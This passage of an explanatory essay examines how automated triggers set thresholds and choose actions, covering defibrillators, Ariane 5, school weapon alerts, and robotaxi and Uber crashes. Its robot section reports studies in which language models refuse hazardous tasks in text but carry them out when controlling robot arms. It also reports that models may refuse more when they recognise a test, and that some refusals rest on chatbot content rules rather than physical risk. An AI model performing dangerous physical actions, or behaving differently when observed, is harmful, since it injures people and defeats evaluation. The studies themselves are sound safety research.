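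The result changes if a false activation can injure someone. Suppose one false refusal in 10,000 leads to a death, perhaps because a driver cannot escape a wildfire or reach a hospital. This adds $1,410 to the average cost of a false refusal, bringing it to $1,460 and raising the threshold to 56%. The same detector, with 36% of its activations correct, should now let the person drive. That becomes the better choice once a false refusal costs more than about $630 on average, which is the $50 plus the cost of one death in roughly 24,000 false refusals. Both the $50 and the one in 10,000 are invented for illustration. The estimate also assumes that a refused drunk driver doesn't take an older car instead.

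To apply the rule, a designer has to convert a sensor reading into a probability, which depends on the base rate. The likelihood ratio of a reading is how many times more likely the reading is with the condition than without it. For a positive result from the 99.9% detector, the ratio is 999. The odds of impairment are 1 to 1,786 before the test and 999 to 1,786 after a positive result, which is again a probability of 36%. With a false refusal costing $50, a likelihood ratio of about 80 would justify acting. At $1,460, the ratio would have to be about 2,300, so the designer would need a better detector or a higher alcohol threshold.

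The harm from a false activation also depends on when the trigger fires. False automatic braking is more dangerous with a lorry close behind. Similarly, a car that won't start usually leaves its driver somewhere safe, but one that stops in a traffic lane may not. IIHS cites nearly 70,000 crashes a year in 2016–18 that involved a disabled vehicle or a person who had got out of one, with 505 deaths. An alcohol reading should therefore need stronger supporting evidence to stop a moving car than to keep a parked one from starting. IIHS recommended that the first systems only prevent trips. It also suggested letting the driver start the engine before the system determines whether the car can move. A driver who is then prevented from leaving would still have heating or cooling while arranging another way home, so a false activation would do less harm even with the same detector.

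### Implanted defibrillators

Implanted defibrillators provide the best experimental evidence on where to set a threshold, because doctors can program similar devices differently and compare the patients' outcomes. The devices treat ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that starts in the heart's lower chambers, and ventricular fibrillation, in which those chambers quiver and pump almost no blood. They can give a shock or use antitachycardia pacing, a burst of small electrical pulses slightly faster than the heart's rhythm, which can interrupt the tachycardia.

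A device normally applies three kinds of test before it treats. *Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks* explains that the heart rate must first exceed a programmed limit for a programmed duration. The rate test catches dangerous rhythms, but exercise and harmless fast rhythms can also push the heart rate over the limit. The duration test excludes short episodes that stop on their own.

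The device then uses rhythm tests to estimate where the fast beats come from. A sudden jump in rate suggests ventricular tachycardia, because exercise raises the rate gradually. Regular spacing between beats also suggests it, because atrial fibrillation, a common disorder of the upper chambers, makes the spacing irregular. Many devices compare the shape of each beat's electrical signal with that of a stored normal beat. A dual-chamber device has a second lead in an upper chamber and can compare the rates of the upper and lower chambers. If the upper chambers are beating faster, the rhythm probably started there.

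These tests still allow some false activations, which cardiologists call inappropriate treatments, meaning that the patient had no ventricular arrhythmia. *Optimal Timing of Cardioverter-Defibrillator Implantation in Patients with Left Ventricular Dysfunction* cites an analysis of an earlier trial, MADIT II, in which atrial fibrillation and other fast rhythms from above the lower chambers caused more than 80% of inappropriate shocks.

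The main experiment is MADIT-RIT, which Moss, Schuger and colleagues (2012), in *Reduction in inappropriate therapy and mortality through ICD programming*, reported. They randomly assigned 1,500 patients to three ways of programming the device. All the patients had it for primary prevention, meaning that they were at risk of a life-threatening arrhythmia but had not yet had one. The settings differed in how long a fast rhythm had to last before treatment began:

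| Programming | 170–199 beats a minute | 200–249 beats a minute | 250 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 2.5 seconds | 1 second | 1 second |
| High-rate | No treatment | 2.5 seconds | 2.5 seconds |
| Delayed | 60 seconds | 12 seconds | 2.5 seconds |

Over an average of 1.4 years, patients with high-rate programming had a first inappropriate treatment at about a fifth of the rate in the conventional group (hazard ratio 0.21). With delayed programming, the rate was about a quarter of that in the conventional group (hazard ratio 0.24). The hazard ratio for death from any cause was 0.45 with high-rate programming (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.85) and 0.56 with delayed programming (0.30 to 1.02). The second interval includes 1, so the delay may have had no effect on deaths.

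The figure of 0.21 is based on the first inappropriate treatment, whether pacing or a shock, although *Optimal Strategies* presents it as a reduction in inappropriate shocks. Much of the reduction was in pacing. *Relation between detection rate and inappropriate shocks* notes that conventional programming in MADIT-RIT led to very high rates of inappropriate pacing between 170 and 200 beats a minute.

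Appropriate treatments became less common too. The American College of Cardiology's trial summary, *Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial–Reduce Inappropriate Therapy* (2012), interprets this as a sign that many slower ventricular tachycardias end on their own. So the conventional settings were treating some patients who had a real arrhythmia but didn't need treatment. Ventricular tachycardia is only a proxy for the condition that matters, which is an arrhythmia that won't stop on its own in time.

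The delayed settings follow the logic of the cost rule. At 170 beats a minute, most patients can safely wait a minute, which gives the rhythm time to end or lets the device gather more evidence. At 250, waiting is far more dangerous, so the device acts after 2.5 seconds. *AHA*, Stuart's news report on the trial, quotes an editorial by the cardiologist Bruce Wilkoff, who advised "waiting for certainty of detection before implementing therapy". He accepted that doctors would then miss some important arrhythmias. Boston Scientific, which makes defibrillators, paid for the trial.

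Another randomised trial, ADVANCE III, changed only the duration test. The standard setting required 18 of the last 24 intervals between beats to be short enough to count as fast, and the longer setting required 30 of 40. At 200 beats a minute, 18 intervals take 5.4 seconds and 30 take 9 seconds. *Optimal Strategies* reports that the longer setting led to fewer inappropriate shocks without more fainting. *Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator Tachycardia Therapies*, a more recent review, describes three randomised trials that all found that longer detection reduced unnecessary treatment with no loss of safety. Meta-analyses, which pool results from several trials, also found fewer deaths with longer detection.

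The OPTION trial suggests that the rate threshold matters less when the rhythm tests have more information. *Relation between detection rate and inappropriate shocks*, an analysis planned after the trial ended, compared shocks at 170 beats a minute or more with those at 200 or more. When only shocks at 200 or more were counted, fewer patients with single-chamber devices had inappropriate shocks, but the number was no different for patients with dual-chamber devices, which could already compare the upper and lower chambers.

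Some doctors have set the threshold higher still. *The Defibrillation Conundrum* describes a registry of more than 500 primary-prevention patients whose devices treated only rhythms above 220 beats a minute. The rate of appropriate treatment was 3.5% a year, and the rate of inappropriate treatment was 2%. If the two rates count comparable events, more than a third of the treatments were false activations even at this threshold. No deaths were attributed to the programming, but the registry had no control group. A device with a high threshold can also miss arrhythmias that do harm slowly. *Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator Tachycardia Therapies* cites case reports of undetected slow ventricular tachycardia that led to worsening heart failure, respiratory failure and acute liver failure.

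### Whether the shocks themselves cause deaths

Fewer patients died in MADIT-RIT's high-rate group, but the trial does not show why. If shocks damage the heart, a false one does much more harm than pain and fright, and the threshold for giving one should be higher. *Optimal Timing* reports that inappropriate shocks doubled the risk of death in the MADIT II analysis, and lists possible mechanisms: a shock can weaken the heart muscle, set off a new arrhythmia or dislodge a clot. *Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator Tachycardia Therapies* cites pooled data on 2,135 patients, in which ventricular arrhythmias treated with shocks were associated with a 20% increase in mortality, but those treated with pacing were not.

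Neither result comes from assigning shocks at random. Patients with failing hearts are more likely to have both arrhythmias and atrial fibrillation, so they would receive more shocks and die sooner even if the shocks were harmless. Adjusting statistically for illness can reduce this problem but can't remove it.

*Impact of Shocks on Mortality in Patients with Ischemic or Dilated Cardiomyopathy* found no significant effect of inappropriate treatment on deaths overall. Mortality was 1.4 percentage points higher after inappropriate shocks, but the study had little chance of detecting a difference smaller than five points. In patients with dilated cardiomyopathy, a disease that enlarges and weakens the heart, inappropriate pacing, but not inappropriate shocks, was associated with more deaths. Nine of the 30 patients in this group who died had received inappropriate pacing, compared with 13 of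 the 116 who survived. These numbers are so small that the association could easily be due to chance.

The American College of Cardiology's summary likewise raised the possibility that pacing does harm, and questioned whether every patient needs it routinely. It called the mortality result "hypothesis generating". That is fair for one trial with such a wide confidence interval, although the later meta-analyses make chance a less likely explanation.

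A doctor choosing between the tested settings does not need to know whether unnecessary pacing is harmful, because the trials compared the combined effects of each setting. The answer matters more to someone designing new settings. If unnecessary pacing is harmless, the cost rule allows a device to pace on weak evidence and keep the shock for stronger evidence. If it also shortens lives, the device should wait for stronger evidence before pacing or shocking.

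## Classifiers and rules moved to a purpose they were not built for

A threshold that suits one job can be badly wrong for another. Engineers often reuse a working classifier or rule because writing and testing a new one is expensive. The reused part may behave as it did before, but the conditions that made its threshold reasonable may not hold in the new job.

Suppose a company has a filter that blocks dangerous requests to a chatbot, and it wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones. Someone who sends 20 harmless messages a day has one blocked about every five days, and can rephrase it. An engineer then connects the same filter to a delivery robot, where it decides once a second whether the robot may keep moving. If 1% of these checks wrongly stop the robot, it will make 36 false stops an hour on average. To keep false stops to about one per eight-hour shift, the filter could err on only one check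 in 28,800.

In practice, successive checks are correlated because each camera image looks much like the one before. A reflection that triggers the filter once may keep triggering it while the reflection stays in view, so the errors cluster into fewer, longer stops. Requiring two positive checks in a row would cut false stops from independent errors to about one every three hours, but it would not prevent a stop caused by a reflection that lasts ten seconds.

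The 1% figure may not hold on the robot, because the filter learned from typed sentences and the robot supplies it with descriptions of a scene or with movement commands. Malicious requests are also much rarer for a delivery robot than for a public chatbot, so a larger share of the robot's stops will be false. "Unsafe" may have meant that a reply would help a criminal, but on the robot it has to mean that a movement would injure someone. A carmaker changes a label's meaning in a similar way when it reuses a drowsiness camera to detect alcohol.

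The consequences of error also change. If a chatbot filter misses a dangerous reply, a person still has to act on it and can choose not to, whereas a robot carries out the action itself, and the result may be permanent. In *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out that a failed attempt can damage an object or leave the robot unable to continue its original plan. Hand-written rules carry similar risks. For instance, a power-protection setting that suits one data centre may harm a grid when many data centres use it.

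### Ariane 5 flight 501

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course about 37 seconds after its ignition sequence began, broke up and exploded. Its guidance software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4, where it had worked well. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to a calculation that the new rocket did not need.

The rocket carried two inertial reference systems, which measured its orientation and movement for the main computer. They had identical hardware and software. One was active, and the other ran alongside it, ready to take over.

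Before launch, each unit aligned itself by working out which way was down and which way was north. This calculation assumes that the rocket is standing still, so its results are meaningless after lift-off. Ariane 4's designers let the calculation run for about 40 seconds into the flight so that, if the countdown stopped in its last few seconds, the launch team could restart it without repeating an alignment that took at least 45 minutes. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need the feature, but the project kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software.

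The alignment calculation produced a value called horizontal bias, which depended on the rocket's horizontal velocity. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4. About 30 seconds after lift-off, the software tried to convert the horizontal bias from a 64-bit number into a 16-bit integer, a format that cannot hold a value above 32,767. The value was too large, so the conversion raised an exception, a signal that the processor cannot complete an instruction.

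The specification required the unit to respond to any exception by reporting a failure, storing the details and shutting down the processor. The backup unit shut down first. The active unit, which ran the same code and measured the same motion, shut down about 0.05 seconds later, so the main computer had no working unit to switch to. The active unit's last output included a diagnostic pattern, which the main computer processed as flight data. The computer then swivelled the engine nozzles as far as they would go to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from the oncoming air, and the force of the air pulled the boosters from the main stage. This correctly triggered the self-destruct system.

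Engineers had looked for this kind of error and found seven variables that could cause a failed conversion. They protected four. They left the other three unprotected because the processor had a workload limit of 80%, and because they believed each was either physically limited or had a large safety margin. That belief was correct for horizontal bias, one of the three, on Ariane 4. The Board found no sign that anyone had checked it against Ariane 5's trajectory, which the project partners had agreed to leave out of the unit's specification.

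That omission also affected the tests. The supplier could have fed simulated Ariane 5 accelerations into a real unit on the ground, and the Board concluded that this would have exposed the fault. Engineers ran many simulations of the complete flight, but with a software model in place of the real units, partly because they considered the units already fully qualified. Ariane 4's successful flights could not reveal the problem either, because its trajectory kept the number within range.

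The misspecified trigger was the rule that shut down the processor. The rule makes sense if an exception comes from a random fault in one unit, because the other unit is then probably healthy. On flight 501, the exception occurred because a number went outside the range that Ariane 4's engineers expected, in both units at once. The Board therefore put more weight on the shutdown than on the failed conversion, and wrote that the shutdown "finally proved fatal".

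The inquiry board for Ariane 5 flight 501 recommended switching off the alignment calculation at lift-off, which alone would have prevented the failure. It also recommended that sensors keep sending their best estimates after an error. That would have helped flight 501, whose sensor hardware was still working, but on Qantas flight 72 a faulty unit kept sending data marked as valid, and the aircraft acted on it. A unit that continues after an exception needs to mark its data as doubtful, and the computer that receives the data needs a rule for using it.

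### The weapon alert at Kenwood High School

Camera-based weapon detection uses a classifier to search security video for objects that look like guns. Its suppliers send the flagged images to human reviewers, so a false alert should take up only a reviewer's time. In 2023, the public schools of Baltimore County, Maryland, introduced a system from the company Omnilert, and by spring 2024 they had connected it to more than 7,000 cameras. On the evening of 20 October 2025, the system flagged a 16-year-old outside Kenwood High School who had been eating a bag of Doritos. Police officers with guns drawn then handcuffed and searched him. According to a lawsuit the students later filed, the officers did the same to his three friends.

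The software issued an alert that an image might show a gun. According to the lawsuit, it gave a probability of 90%, Matthews (2026) reports in *What is Omnilalert?* Maryland's Inspector General for Education found that the software had responded to the position and angle of the student's hand, according to a finding quoted in The Baltimore Banner. An Omnilert spokesman told Griffin (2025) that the lighting, the colouring of the bag and the way the student held it were to blame, and that most people would still take the object in the image for a gun. The student, whom police had shown the image, said it looked like a bag of chips.

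Omnilert's monitoring team looked at the image first and forwarded it within seconds. According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff & Community Update* (2025), the alert went out at 7:04 p.m., and by 7:06 two school safety officials and a police representative had reviewed and cancelled it. Under the school system's procedure, its safety department decides whether to call the police, so the responsible people had reached the right decision within two minutes.

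But the alert had gone to 15 people, five in the school system and ten in the police department. The principal received it as a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. The inspector general found that someone viewing an alert this way on a phone can easily miss the message cancelling it. At 7:17 the principal contacted the police officer assigned to the school, who called the local precinct because it was after school hours. The first officer arrived at 7:23, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. According to the lawsuit, as Simpson (2026) describes it in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*, the responding officers had not seen the cancellation.

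The students' lawyer told WMAR-2 News in *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police* that the principal had overridden the cancellation, but the school system says she did not know about the cancellation. The school system's account changed. Two days after the incident, Griffin reported its position that the principal had followed protocol by contacting the school's officer. The update of 28 October said that principals receive alerts only for awareness and should take any concerns to senior school officials. No court had ruled on the lawsuit's allegations when IBTimes UK reported them in *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*.

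Strictly, the classifier was not a trigger, because a person made every decision that led to the police response. But the system still had some of the weakness of a one-of-many vote, because one recipient of the alert could start an armed response, and three qualified reviewers could not stop it by cancelling the alert in the software. The message also became more certain as people passed it on. The software had flagged a possible gun for people to check, but the officers heard about a person with a weapon, although nobody had gained any new evidence of one. WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports the inspector general's related finding that the school system loses control of an alert once police are involved.

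Omnilert told CBS News that the system "operated as designed" (*Baltimore County students sue over AI system*), and the superintendent at the time defended it in similar terms. After the students sued, the company apologised for what they had gone through and said it sends reviewers anything that could be a firearm because missing a real gun is the worst outcome. That reasoning supports a low threshold as long as a false alert takes only a few seconds of a reviewer's time, but it does not support sending armed police on the same evidence. According to the lawsuit, one officer thanked the students for not running away, which he said would have been "a real problem".

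The published figures show how much those two uses differ. Matthews reports that the inspector general found Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects the software first flagged. Of the alerts that reached the school system between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1% required anyone to notify the police. If both figures describe the same period, 10,000 initial flags led to about 400 alerts, and fewer than four of those required notifying the police. A score of 90% therefore should not be read as a 90% chance that police are needed. Some of the alerts showed replica guns or other objects worth checking, so the lawsuit goes too far in describing more than 99% of them as false positives.

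The students' lawyer says the county has 12 false positives a day. Across 7,000 cameras, that is about one per camera every 19 months. A supplier could fairly call each camera's record good, but county staff would still have thousands of false alerts to review over two years.

Much less is known about missed guns. Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (2026) reports that a student killed a classmate at a Nashville high school in January 2025 while Omnilert's system was running. The company said that he had not shown the gun within view of the cameras running the software. The system uses guns visible to a camera as a proxy for guns in the building, and better image recognition would not help it detect a gun that stays out of view. Criminologist Beidi Dong told Undark that the algorithms work well scientifically but that nobody yet knows how well they perform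 in real settings.

Human review alone does not solve the problem. Software from another supplier, ZeroEyes, flagged a clarinet as a gun at a Florida middle school. Jacobs reports in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet* that the company's analysts are supposed to confirm every detection before notifying anyone, yet the school still locked down. Limiting who receives alerts may help more. Charles County, also in Maryland, sends Omnilert's alerts only to its security team, and its safety director told Griffin that the district had had no false positives. He gave no figures, and he may not count toy guns as errors. The inspector general advised Baltimore County to review how many people receive alerts, and to have staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees alerts in the same format.

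### Text safety filters on robots

Some robots now take instructions in ordinary language. A language model, or a vision-language model that also processes camera images, turns the request into a plan, a program or a series of movements. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, and may add a separate filter or written rules. A judgment that the model learned from text, and that in a chat would change only the words on the screen, then determines whether a robot's arm moves.

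*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) describes SafeGate, a system that applies such checks before and during a task. A language model first lists the hazards in the command, the surroundings and the needs of the person the robot serves. The system then matches each hazard to a human-written template. Fixed rules reject the command if a severe hazard cannot be prevented, and refer it to a person if crucial information is missing or no template fits. Otherwise they authorise it, with conditions that the robot must meet while it works. Some of these are abort conditions, which halt the robot immediately.

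The rules are predictable, but if the language model's list omits a hazard, no rule fires and the system authorises the command. Obi and colleagues tested SafeGate on 230 commands, 30 simulated scenarios and a physical robot. They report that it accepted significantly fewer defective commands while still accepting a high share of harmless ones.

Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026), in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, measured whether models' own refusals survive the move to a robot. They gave seven leading models five hazardous tasks: stabbing "the thing that's not the bread" when the other object was a baby doll, putting a can of compressed air on a burner, putting a screwdriver into a toaster, putting a lithium power bank into water, and pouring bleach and ammonia into one cup. The tasks stayed the same while the form of the model's output changed. In simulation, with all models and tasks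 combined, the refusal rates were:

| What the model had to produce | Refused |
|---|---|
| Written instructions for a user | 73% |
| A written plan, after being told it controlled a robot | 84% |
| A program for the robot, without camera images | 25% |
| Gripper movements, from camera images | 19% |
| Gripper movements, with a list of the objects as well | 18% |
| Joint angles, from camera images | 19% |

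On a physical robot, six of the models refused 18% of 612 trials when they commanded the gripper. Three of them also commanded joint angles and refused 41% of 252 trials, compared with 31% in simulation. Sun and colleagues found the sharpest contrast in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which refused every written request but never refused when it controlled the real robot.

Poor object recognition explains part of the drop. GPT-6 Sol, for example, never recognised the doll as a doll. But the models did little better when the prompt named the objects, so recognition cannot explain all of it. Given the same list of objects, they refused to put the power bank in water in 68 of 70 written plans and in none of the gripper trials. On the real robot, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 read the bleach and ammonia labels in 21 of 22 trials, then attempted the task in 18 of those 21. The models agreed to heat the can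 in 174 runs and did not mention pressure, explosion or flammability in any of them, although they cite these dangers in text.

The models also seemed to check for danger mainly at the start of a task. Only 12 of 214 safety refusals came partway through, and in 11 of those the warning sign was already legible in the first image. A robot that relies on such a model has little protection against a hazard that appears after it starts moving.

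Models refused the doll task most often. On the real robot, with gripper commands, they refused it in 70 of 118 trials, compared with 8 of 254 for the can and the power bank together and none of 120 for the toaster. In 35 of the 69 doll refusals that came before any movement, the model's reason was that the doll might be a real infant. That is a sensible reason to stop, since even a small chance of stabbing a child is worse than an unnecessary refusal. In another 22, the reason was what the doll represented, such as "simulated violence against a child". This reason fits a rule about what a chatbot may depict better than a rule about physical injury. The models therefore applied a standard meant for text to an act that would have damaged a toy, although they almost always agreed to heat a pressurised can.

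Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one wording of each task, used small groups and had another language model label the simulated results. They also note that models may refuse more often when they recognise a test, so refusal rates in ordinary use could be even lower. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) also found frequent compliance in a larger simulation, in which 72 models were given 270 harmful instructions for a medical robot and complied with 54.4% of them on average. It suggests that refusals may weaken when robots require models to answer in structured commands instead of ordinary sentences, which fits the low refusal rate that Sun and colleagues found when models wrote programs.

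Both of these tests used only harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. They measure missed hazards, but not how often a model would refuse a harmless task or halt one halfway. SafeGate's tests included harmless commands, but they too took place in simulation and experiments. None of these studies provides data from robots in everyday use, and the 36 false stops an hour in the earlier example come from an assumed error rate.

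A basic field measurement would take little time. If the robot checks once a second and errors are independent, 24 hours of harmless work without a false stop would give 95% confidence that false stops average no more than one per eight-hour shift. A tester would need to spread those hours over many rooms, objects and people, because the test can't reveal false stops caused by a particular reflection if the robot never encounters it.

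## What the machine does once the trigger fires

A trigger can detect the right condition and still cause harm if its designer tied that condition to the wrong action. Conversely, a car's misclassification of a pedestrian as a cyclist is harmless if the car brakes for both. Misclassification does the most damage when the categories lead to different actions and one of those actions is dangerous in the actual situation.

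### The Cruise collision in San Francisco

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, made a harmless classification error and then a harmful one about a quarter of a second later. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the sequence from two reports that Cruise commissioned, one by a law firm and one by Exponent.

The Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver had set off side by side from a traffic light. A pedestrian crossing against her signal passed through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph. The Cruise software had predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian that were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for a possible collision between them. Less than a second after the impact, it stopped tracking her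 continuously and recognised her only intermittently.

The impact threw her into the Cruise car's lane, about 21 feet ahead of it. The software ordered the car to brake about half a second later. By then it had stopped classifying her as a pedestrian and registered only that something occupied the road. This error did no harm, because the software treated an unidentified obstacle as a possible person and braked anyway. But it braked late, and the car had slowed by only half a mile per hour when it hit her at 18.6 mph. In its summary of the findings, Cruise wrote that the car "unavoidably struck her". Koopman, citing Exponent's analysis, says that braking as soon as she entered the lane would have avoided contact.

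According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), a collision detection subsystem selected the car's response to a crash based on who else was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. The car stayed where it was after some collisions and pulled over out of traffic after many others. The harmful error was that the subsystem classified this frontal impact as a lateral one and therefore selected the pull-over response.

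The car stopped 1.78 seconds after hitting the pedestrian. Its left front wheel had already run over her, and she was under the car. It moved off again 0.05 seconds later and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. Her body resisted the movement, which made a wheel spin, and the software responded to the slip by gradually stopping the car. Without that response, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet. A camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them.

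The label was wrong partly because the subsystem relied on tracking from just before the impact, when the car's own body hid much of the pedestrian from its laser sensors. A map error also contributed. The software did not register that the car was already in the outermost lane, so it tried to pull over.

Exponent found no hardware or software failure. Better tracking would have prevented the dragging, but so would a rule against moving on the basis of one uncertain label. Koopman argues for a rule that would keep the car still after a collision until it has located everyone nearby, including anyone who might be underneath it. He also thinks a short wait for remote staff is justified. Cruise's remote assistants in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact and could see and hear what had happened, but the car was already pulling over without waiting for them. They would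 have needed a little longer than five seconds to make sense of the slightly delayed video.

The car was trying to reach what engineers call a *minimal risk condition*. Koopman points out that the industry's standard definition requires only a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, not the lowest risk available. He suggests that Cruise may have chosen to pull over so readily because its stranded cars had blocked streets and drawn heavy public criticism. A blocked lane is a real problem, especially for an ambulance, but a car that stays put for half a minute can still pull over afterwards, whereas the 20 feet of dragging could not be undone.

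Cruise recalled the software on all 950 of its driverless cars. Cruise said in its filing that with the update the car would have remained stationary on 2 October, but not whether the company had improved the classification or changed what the car does when the classification is uncertain. The difference matters because a better classifier helps only in the collisions it classifies correctly. Cruise estimated that without the update, a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. If 950 cars each drove 100 miles a day, that would be once every three and a half months to three years. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which closed the regulator's investigation, notes that Cruise had ceased operating by then, so the remedy never had a long test on public roads.

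### Waymo's flooded roads and school buses

Unlike the Cruise software, which chose the wrong action because it had the wrong label, a car belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, failed to stop for a hazard it had labeled correctly. On 20 April 2026, the car, which had no passengers, came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), it detected water that might be too deep to cross and "proceeded at reduced speed". Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles for the defect, which the report describes as affecting faster roads, where the car may slow but not stop when it detects a lane that may be impassable.

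Slowing was a sensible first step. At 40 mph, a car that brakes at a moderate 3 metres per second squared needs about 53 metres to stop, but at 15 mph it needs less than 8. A slower car can therefore get closer to the water, and see it better, before it has to decide whether to stop. But it must still stop if it can't rule out deep water, because it can lose control there even at the lower speed.

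Waymo's first remedy used weather restrictions and map changes to try to keep cars away from floods, but did not change how a car responds to one. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), a letter dated 11 May, told the company that it still had to describe a final remedy. Claims Journal's *Waymo Suspends Service in Atlanta as Robotaxis Stumped by Floods* (2026) reports that nine days later, when storms hit Atlanta, another empty Waymo drove into a flooded road and got stuck. Restricting where cars go depends on predicting where the water will be, so a car still needs to respond correctly to a flood that nobody predicted.

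A passenger's account in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026) suggests that detection also failed at times. She said her taxi entered a flooded road at normal speed, whereas the recall describes a car that slows. About 15 minutes earlier, it had tried to pull over for safety and got stuck in a flooded church car park, and a customer service agent had to reverse it out. If her account is right, the car drove into the water while pulling over, a manoeuvre meant to put it in a safe state.

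Waymo had also paused its service in San Antonio in late April, and resumed it in September after updates that included floodwater detection, according to KSAT's *Waymo launches fully autonomous ride-hailing service in San Antonio* (2026). In November, several of its taxis stalled on San Francisco streets in heavy rain, and Waymo halted service for a day. It suspended service again before the next storms arrived, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). Keeping the fleet parked prevents taxis from driving into water or blocking the road beside it, but this is only possible when the storm has been forecast.

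In an earlier Waymo fault, one rule cancelled another's correct action. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped, or began to stop, for a school bus with its red lights flashing, and then drove on while children might still have been crossing. The software also had a rule against obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses, and it moved the car on if it determined that the car was in the bus's way. That rule is reasonable when a bus is trying to leave, but the rule to wait should have taken priority while the bus was letting children off.

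The second rule had been in the software for some time without causing this behaviour. It began to do so only after an August 2025 update changed how the software predicted the actions of other road users. As a result, the software more often classified the car as obstructing a bus. An engineer who tested only the changed prediction method could easily have missed its effect on the unchanged rule. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations related to the fault and no collisions. Its remedy reordered the priorities so that waiting for the bus came first.

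The update may not have been enough. *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, says that NHTSA has opened an inquiry into whether the update failed, and that most of the violations under review happened after Waymo installed it. The cars in those later violations may have had a different fault, such as not recognising the bus.

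Waymo's construction-zone recall leaves the same uncertainty. On 18 May 2026, seven of its cars drove between cones into closed freeway lanes around San Francisco. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes this to software that wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" did not recognise the construction zone. These faults need different repairs, because a better classifier would not help a car that recognises the cones but gives them too low a priority. Waymo's update addressed both faults, but by November California had barred its cars from freeways after further incidents, and the company had issued another recall for closed lanes.

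### One second in Tempe

Even the right action can come too late to help. On 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published the sequence of events in its 2019 report.

The car's radar first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was more than 100 metres away and travelling at 44 mph. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, and then alternated between the two. It changed the classification to a bicycle at 2.6 seconds before impact, back to an unknown object at 1.5 seconds, and to a bicycle again at 1.2 seconds. She was crossing away from a crosswalk, and the design did not account for pedestrians who did that.

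The software used these labels to predict where an object would go. It might predict that a vehicle in the next lane would continue along that lane, and it might treat an unknown object as stationary. Each time the label changed, the software also stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path, though those positions would have shown something moving steadily towards the car's lane. The Cruise car braked for an obstacle it could not identify, but Uber's software had to settle on what the object was before it could predict a collision.

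The trigger fired 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second delay, which it called *action suppression*, because the software had been producing false alarms and engineers worried that the car would brake or swerve violently for no reason. During the delay, the software held back braking while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or until the person in the driver's seat took over. That person was looking at a phone. When the delay ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, an alarm sounded and the software began to slow the car gradually. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

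The delay made the collision inevitable only in combination with Uber's limit on the software's braking, which was 7 metres per second squared. At 1.2 seconds, the car was travelling at 43 mph and was about 22 metres from her, but it needed 26 metres to stop at that rate. Immediate full braking would still have cut the speed at impact to about 17 mph, or about 31 mph if the brakes took half a second to build up force. But Uber designed the software not to brake hard when full braking could only soften a collision, and relied on the human operator instead.

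When the software first labelled Herzberg a bicycle, she was still about 50 metres away and the car needed 29 to stop. The time to check for a false alarm was therefore the first three or four seconds after detection, while the car still had room to wait before braking. Uber's system always waited one second, whether the car had ten seconds left or barely more than one. The delayed defibrillator settings in the MADIT-RIT trial were better in principle because they used a shorter wait for more dangerous rhythms.

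Volvo's automatic emergency braking was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system active, and the car avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result, and a simulation does not reproduce every detail of a dark road. Still, Uber accepted the main criticism of its own design after the crash, removing the one-second delay and allowing hard braking even when a collision was unavoidable.

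The NTSB gave the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures among the contributing factors. The delay was a reasonable response to unnecessary braking only if someone else was ready to brake during the delay.

### Warn, limit, then stop

Uber's designers had to choose between braking hard on weak evidence and waiting for better evidence. A graded response offers steps in between. The machine warns if the evidence is weak, limits its speed or force if the evidence is moderate, and stops if the evidence is strong.

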